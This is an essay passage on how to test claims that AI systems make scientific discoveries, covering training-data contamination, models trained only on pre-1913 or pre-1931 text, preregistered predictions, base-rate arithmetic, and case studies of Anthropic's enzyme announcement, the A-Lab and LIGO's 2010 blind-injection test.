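There is some evidence, though, that a model can pose research questions itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspect the model posed these itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this and published the prompts for only ten of the results, so nobody outside the company can check.

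If the suspicion is right, the model can invent good questions within an established field. LIGO's physicists had to do that many times, for example when they asked how much the ground would shake a mirror hanging from a pendulum. Deciding that gravitational waves deserved decades of work was a different sort of choice, because the reward was so distant and uncertain. I know of no AI system that has made a comparable choice, although no one has really given a system the chance.

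In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents received a good question and proposed sensible first ideas, so an inability to choose a starting question can't explain what went wrong. They did worse at choosing what to ask next after an idea had failed. David Africa, another of the original authors, noticed that one agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting with each one it discarded.

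### Slow and costly experiments

A mathematician's experiments take place on paper or in a computer. LIGO needed vacuum tubes 4 km long, and then it had to wait for two black holes to merge. Faster thinking can't shorten that part. If a fraction *s* of a project consists of building and waiting, and a machine does everything else *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

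This never exceeds 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. If half of the 43 years between Weiss's report and the detection went into construction and observing, even an infinitely fast thinker would have needed more than 21 years.

Simulation can remove some of the waiting. It did so for the network that steadied LIGO's mirrors, but only because there was already a working detector to simulate. Outside physics, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but *The New York Times* reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

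Slow experiments clearly limit how quickly a machine could repeat LIGO's achievement, but they are a much less convincing explanation for why agents struggle with open-ended research today. Kirgis and colleagues chose projects that ran entirely on computers, and the agents could have done many more experiments than they did. Much of the work that led to LIGO didn't have to wait for equipment either, including Weiss's noise analysis and the long argument over whether gravitational waves were real.

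### Why did models that know so much discover so little?

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models hadn't made a single discovery by connecting facts from different fields, even though they have memorized a large part of human knowledge. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice such connections, and that one might suggest a cure for a disease.

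Amodei wasn't sure, but he thought the models were not yet skilled enough to put together what they knew. The writer Scott Alexander later replied that people also miss most of the connections between things they know until something draws attention to them. In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that models lack anything like a wandering mind. He proposed a program that repeatedly picks two ideas at random, prompts a model to look for links between them, and uses another model to discard the dull links.

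The results from 2026 suggest that skill was a large part of it. All five models in the Erdős test had the same rules and the same library of papers, but only the newest solved anything. Some of the successes are also the kind of connection Patel had in mind. According to Leech and colleagues, the manuscript on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that drew on a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

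Whether anyone gave a model a problem to try also mattered. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results from Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes an observer who says that two older models, already public, had since proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. They apparently had the ability, and someone only had to ask. But whoever asked them already knew that Astra had succeeded, which removed much of the uncertainty about whether the problem was worth the effort.

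Patel's example, a medical cure, is a much harder case. A model could generate thousands of plausible links between drugs and diseases in an afternoon, but doctors would have to test each one on patients, and a trial can take years.

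## How to test a claim of machine discovery

Any current language model has been trained on text about LIGO, so asking it to design a gravitational-wave detector mainly tests recall. This problem, called contamination, occurs when a test's answers, or close descriptions of them, are in a system's training data. The answer can also get in when a model searches the web, when a user pastes it into a conversation, or when a researcher who knows it unintentionally builds it into the set-up, as may have happened when Urania's developers chose the components for its grid.

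Contamination matters most when the task is very hard. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of deriving a theory by itself, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is in its training text, in which case it will certainly give the right answer. If the model succeeds, a leak is about five times as likely as a real derivation (0.05 against 0.95 × 0.01).

One way to test whether a model is only reciting LIGO's design is to change the problem so that the design no longer works. For example, we could ask for a detector for an imaginary wave that comes from directly overhead and stretches both of LIGO's arms by the same amount. LIGO compares its arms with each other, so it would not detect this wave, and a model that only recited its design would fail. But a model that passes has adapted a known instrument, which is easier than inventing one.

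### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis has proposed a stricter test, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest material in its training data. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't change its cutoff, and the model can't reliably imitate the period's prose either. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model examples of old writing, but its output still didn't match the style of the time. Further training on old text produced passages that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model may need to learn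 from period text from the start.

Several groups have built such models. A token here is a word or part of a word, and English words average about one and a third tokens.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946, depending on the version |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
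| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | Before 1913 |

Daily.dev describes Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, as a tool for studying how people of a period saw the world. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford present their model in *Introducing talkie*. The model was the largest of its kind when it came out on 27 April 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026). TypewriterLM followed in June, with *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026).

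The early results reveal more about the models' outlook than about their ability to make discoveries. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. On his blog, Willison describes a more relevant test, in which models trained on pre-1931 text are shown a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked to write new ones. Talkie's developers also raise Hassabis's question about general relativity, but as a goal for research.

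Talkie can't be used for his test because its training text runs to 1930, more than a decade after newspapers began writing about general relativity. TypewriterLM and the earliest Ranke-4B have about the right cutoff.

Even these models may contain some later knowledge. A library may list a 1950 reprint under the date of the first edition, or an old book may come with a modern introduction. TypewriterLM's developers list such leakage among their main difficulties and describe steps to reduce it. Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions, because they usually use examples written by modern people or modern models. TypewriterLM's developers therefore designed a form of this training that restricts what the responses may contain.

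One can look for leaks by measuring a language model's prediction error, averaged over the tokens, on descriptions of events after its cutoff. This is the same error used in training. Talkie's developers calculated it for short descriptions of historical events, as part of studying how well such models predict the future. If a model with a 1930 cutoff has no higher error on the events of 1940 than on those of 1925, its training data probably included text about the later events. The method is better at detecting leaks about wars and elections than a single leaked footnote on the bending of light, which may be enough to invalidate a physics test.

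### Why a failure would tell us little

If one of these models fails to find general relativity, the most obvious explanation is that it was trained on too little text. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 200 billion words, which is roughly a hundredth of the 20 to 30 trillion that Russell gave for modern models. TypewriterLM had about 40 billion words. Developers can't collect much more, because people wrote far less before 1913 and much of what they wrote survives only as poor scans.

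Language is another problem. TypewriterLM trained only on English text, but Einstein published in German, and the standard account of the mathematics he needed for curved space was in French. A physicist in 1911 who read only English would have started well behind Einstein.

A model that gets one prompt and an hour of computing has not had a chance comparable to Einstein's. He took eight years to develop general relativity. In 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1912 he needed his friend Marcel Grossmann to point him to the right mathematics.

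Two comparisons would make a failure more informative. The researchers could first give the model physics exams from its own period. If it can't solve problems that students solved in 1910, we should expect it to fail to revolutionise physics. They could also train a second model of the same size on the same amount of modern text and give it other hard problems in physics. If that model does badly too, the first model probably failed because of its size or the amount of text, and the absence of the answers from its training text may not have mattered.

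An early error by Einstein would make a success easier to check. In 1911, he calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. The complete theory gives about 1.75 because it also includes the curvature of space. If a model with a 1911 cutoff outputs 0.83, it may be repeating Einstein's paper. If it outputs 1.75 and a derivation that supports it, either it has gone beyond its training text or it had access to later information.

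To test whether a system could invent LIGO's detector, its training text should end just before Weiss's 1972 report. None of the models in the table has a cutoff near then, probably partly because of copyright. Books published in the United States up to 1930 are now free to use, but a developer would need permission for much of the text from the next four decades. A cutoff in early September 2015 would be easier because so much of the web already existed. However, text from before that date includes Advanced LIGO's design, so this cutoff would only work for testing whether a system can recognise or interpret the signal.

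### Using results that nobody has published

Researchers can test a modern model fairly without changing its training if the answer is still secret. Biologists have tested predictions this way since 1994 in a competition called CASP. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet released. Competitors receive only each protein's sequence of building blocks and submit a predicted shape, which independent assessors compare with the measurements. In 2020, AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as experiments for around two-thirds of the proteins. The result quickly convinced many biologists because the answers had not been available to copy.

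First Proof and the study of rejected agent research used unpublished work in the same way. LIGO could do the same with its December data release. A team could freeze its search program before the release, run it once, and compare its candidates with the collaboration's unpublished list. The program must not use LIGO's earlier public alerts, because they reveal the times of the strongest events.

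Researchers can use a secret answer to test a model only once. After they send the problem to a company's servers, they depend on the company's promise not to train on it, and the paper will make the answer public anyway. Including a question in the test is also a clue that someone has found an interesting answer.

### Predictions registered before the experiment

If nobody knows the answer yet, it can't have leaked into the system. The system makes a prediction, its developers deposit a dated copy where they can't alter it, and other people then do the experiment.

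Physicists tested general relativity this way in 1919. Before the solar eclipse that May, they knew that starlight passing the Sun's edge should bend by 1.75 arcseconds if Einstein's full theory was right, and by half that if light fell like any other object under Newton's law. British expeditions photographed stars near the darkened Sun from Brazil and the island of Príncipe. Their two main results were about 2.0 and 1.6 arcseconds, both closer to Einstein's value.

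However, a third telescope gave about 0.9, close to the other prediction. The astronomers gave this result little weight because the images were out of focus. A 1979 re-measurement of the photographic plates supported their decision, but readers in 1919 had to trust that the astronomers would have been just as strict with blurred images that favoured Einstein. Someone who registers a prediction should therefore also register the rules for throwing out data.

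They also need to register every prediction. If a system makes 20 predictions that each have a 5% chance of coming true by luck, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

A company that publishes only the successful one will look impressive about two times in three, even if its system knows nothing.

### Judging a claim that someone has already made

Most claims of machine discovery arrive as announcements, with no registered prediction to check. Five questions then help to work out what the machine did:

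1. What did the system start with, including text, data, tools and components?
2. Who chose the question, and how narrow was it?
3. How many other attempts did people or programs discard?
4. Would a simpler search have found the same thing?
5. Who confirmed the result, and did they have a stake in it?

The third question is often the hardest for outsiders to answer. Unusually, Adamczewski and Bloom reported the 172 failed attempts in their Erdős test as well as the successes.

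Discarded attempts matter because even a good check lets some false results through. Suppose a system produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are true. The check passes 90% of the true ones and only 2% of the false ones. It passes 9 true proposals and about 20 of the 990 false ones, so about 29 pass in total. The chance that a proposal is true, given that it passed, is

$$\frac{0.9\times 10}{0.9\times 10+0.02\times 990}=\frac{9}{28.8}\approx 31\%$$

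Each of the 29 proposals is more likely to be false than true, even though the check is wrong about only 2% of false proposals. Someone who hears about only one of the 29 might mistake that 2% for the chance that it's false.

The quality of the proposals matters as much as the check. If 100 of the 1,000 were true, the same check would pass 90 true proposals and 18 false ones, so 83% of those that pass would be true. A second, independent check of the same quality also helps. Applied to the original 29, it would leave about 8 true proposals and fewer than one false one. But if both checks rely on the same faulty measurement, the second will pass most of the mistakes the first one missed.

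### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026) announced that its model had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences lie next to the gene for this enzyme. The finding attracted a lot of attention because the row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

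Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that they examined more than 200,000 enzymes, narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20, and wrote a detailed report on each. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA, counted them, measured the gaps between them, and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

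Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his claim that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. He says he first identified the enzymes in 2022. According to elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, his group had named them "jumbotrons" but had not published the work. He had given Claude drafts of his thesis, and he says it could also access the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

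Mestre says information from his group may have reached the model through training, but he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists already knew more and guided the search more closely than the announcement suggests. He told CNN that he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work and could not prove that it had.

Anthropic denies the first explanation. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, the company said that Claude did not train on users' conversations and that the biology team has no access to them. The company also said it knew of no earlier published description of the system. On the second explanation, Anthropic said its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted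 by Claude model*.

In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say the agents' session records show that Claude found the family by examining the DNA directly and recognising unusual repeats. They also traced this recognition to activity inside the model that responds to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that the agent noticed the repeats in the data, but it can't show why the agent considered them interesting. It may have done so partly because it had read about something similar.

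Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme in a giant virus, along with the noncoding DNA beside it. If Mestre's unpublished work doesn't count, the new parts were the repeats, their link to the partner gene, and the idea that all three form one system.

People made a good choice of enzyme type, since reverse transcriptases had already led to useful tools, and the agents then chose the candidates. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that this was a real change from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin emphasised the people involved. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel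 Prize for CRISPR.

A simpler search might have worked as well. Programs that find repeated DNA have existed since the 1990s, and one could be run on the DNA around all 200,000 enzymes. Yoon and colleagues argue that such automated searches only find features their designers thought of in advance. This is a good argument, because it is easy to think of searching for repeats once someone has found them. It would be fairer to ask specialists who haven't heard of the result to choose ten features to search for, and then check whether any of them chose repeats.

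Anthropic's experiments suggest that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs when the virus infects a cell. Nobody knows what the system does, and the report had not been peer-reviewed when Anthropic announced it. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Mestre says that the system is nothing like CRISPR, but his claim to have found it first is some of the best evidence that it exists.

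Two groups finding the same thing is not suspicious in itself, because the DNA was in public databases. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The company could do more to settle the matter by repeating the search with a model that finished training before Mestre's first upload. It could also measure how well the original model predicts the text of his private drafts, compared with paraphrases of them. If it predicted the drafts much better, it had probably trained on them. Outside biologists could read the prompts and complete session records to see how much guidance the agents received.

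### The A-Lab's materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* how it tried to make compounds that calculations had predicted should be stable. The system planned recipes using machine learning and the published literature, robots mixed and heated the powders, and programs interpreted the results. The lab produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%, as Chemistry World reported.

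The programs identified each product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so every compound has its own pattern. But similar compounds have similar patterns, and a powder may contain several compounds.

Palgrave (2024), a chemist at University College London, and colleagues at Princeton concluded in a critique published in March that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable and argued that the predictions had ignored disorder. In many real crystals, two kinds of metal atom are mixed at random over the same positions. The calculations assumed an ordered arrangement, so a well-known disordered compound could appear on the target list as a new, ordered one.

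Szymanski and the A-Lab team responded in *Author Correction* (2026). They accept that readers could misinterpret "novel", by which they say they meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and found that the platform had been right about 36 of 40 compounds, with the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Removing it from the list of targets too would give a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%.

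The team that made the original claim also did the new analysis, though reviewers assessed it. For a more independent check, a laboratory with no connection to either side could remake some of the compounds and examine them with a second method.

"New to the platform" is a reasonable standard for testing a machine's ability. If the A-Lab made a compound without having been trained on a recipe for it, that is some evidence of its ability, even if a chemist made the same compound in 1970. CASP works the same way, since the experimenters already know the protein structures that entrants try to predict. But a discovery has to be new to science, and most people who read "novel materials" in a title would take it to mean that. The compound in the training data wasn't new even to the platform.

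The A-Lab's targets also came from people and from earlier calculations. Its job was closer to building a detector from a finished design than to deciding what to build. A useful test would compare its results with those of an experienced chemist using standard recipes on the same 58 targets, because many oxides form when someone grinds the right powders together and heats them.

### The false signal of 2010

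LIGO had to test whether it could detect gravitational waves before there was a known one to check its results against. Its leaders let a small team secretly add false signals to the detectors. The team could use the actuators that hold the mirrors in position to move them as a passing wave would. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not whether or when it would.

On 16 September 2010, a search program flagged a strong signal within minutes of its arrival. The signal rose in pitch, as one from two heavy bodies spiralling together would. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the "Big Dog". The collaboration alerted astronomers, who used telescopes to look for a flash of light in that part of the sky.

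For the next six months, the LIGO and Virgo teams treated the signal as possibly real. They checked the instruments, estimated the masses of the two bodies, and used time-shifted data to estimate that noise would produce something similar less than once in about 7,000 years. They concluded that they had evidence for a gravitational wave and prepared a paper to announce it. At a meeting in California in March 2011, the secret team revealed that it had added the signal.

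The test showed that the programs could find such a signal in real noise, and that several hundred people could agree on what it was and how confident to be in it. The teams had also noticed an earlier secret signal, in September 2007, but decided it wasn't significant enough to claim a detection. So they didn't announce every promising event, even though they knew the next one might be the first real detection.

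The false signal had limits as a test. It came from the same theory as the templates, so finding it did not show that real waves match the theory. It also moved the mirrors directly, so finding it could not prove that a gravitational wave would move them. And one success is weak evidence of how often a search succeeds, since a search that finds only half of such signals would pass a single test half the time. If a search finds all 20 of 20 hidden signals, we can be fairly confident that it finds at least 86% of signals like those, because a search with a lower rate would find all 20 less than 5% of the time.

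The practice also helped in 2015, when the real signal arrived. Many members first assumed it was another secret test, so the collaboration checked the records of everything that could have moved the mirrors and found that nobody had added a signal.

Other fields could copy this method. Anthropic could ask an outside biologist to invent several plausible enzyme systems with odd features, hide them in some copies of the DNA database, and leave other copies unchanged. The reports would show how often the agents find a system that is certainly not in their training data, and how often they report a discovery when there is none.

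### A test of the LIGO question

The question of whether a learning system could do what LIGO's physicists did combines four questions, and each needs its own test. In each test, the system should have what the physicists had at the time, but no description of the solution.

| Stage | What the system may use | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the signal | Detector noise recorded before 14 September 2015, and waveforms calculated from theory | It finds the 2015 signal, and at least as many hidden signals as the standard searches for the same number of false alarms |
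| Designing and controlling the detector | Text and known components up to the end of 1971, and later a working prototype to control | Its design is at least 1,000 times as sensitive as Weber's bars in an independent simulation, and its controller keeps the prototype stable for a week without adding more noise than the usual one |
| Finding the theory | Text up to 1911 in all the main scientific languages | Its theory gives the right values for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, and the strength of gravitational waves to within a factor of two, with no number adjusted to fit |
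| Carrying out open-ended research | Everything known today, a budget and ten years | It chooses a question and directs the work, and an independent group confirms a result that nobody knew before |

A test of recognition should rely more on hidden signals than on the 2015 signal, because every developer knows what that one looks like. A separate team should hide about a hundred signals in several months of data. Most could be mergers, but some should have shapes that match no template. On those, the program should be compared with the kind of template-free search that flagged the 2015 signal. The developers must submit their program before they see any of the data.

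The design task should ask only for a way to detect the waves that general relativity predicts. It shouldn't mention light, because deciding to use light was part of the achievement. The design needn't be an interferometer. The system must supply a noise analysis like Weiss's, and experts should check that it includes every source of noise that would limit the instrument and gets the size of each to within a factor of ten. Otherwise a design could reach the target on paper by leaving out a source of noise. Until someone trains a model with a 1971 cutoff, the best substitute is to give a current model an altered problem, such as detecting a wave that stretches both arms of an interferometer equally.

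In the theory test, the system must do more than say that gravity travels in waves. Henri Poincaré suggested in 1905 that gravitational waves travel at the speed of light, so the idea would be in the training text. The text would also include the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, so the theory must predict numbers that are not in the text as well, such as the 1.75 arcseconds by which the Sun bends starlight passing its edge. The predicted strength of the waves can be off by a factor of two because Einstein made an error of that size in 1918, and it would be unfair to demand more accuracy from a machine.

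The last test cannot be done quickly. Researchers could give a system the physics of 1969 and Weber's claims, and see whether it would propose an independent repeat or start building bar detectors of its own. But the judges would know that LIGO succeeded, and would probably favour a plan that resembles it. A test on a current question avoids this problem but takes much longer. At the start, the system should register its choice of question, its reasons, and the results that would make it give up. It should also run several projects alongside others chosen by physicists with the same budget, because most ambitious projects fail, whoever picks them.
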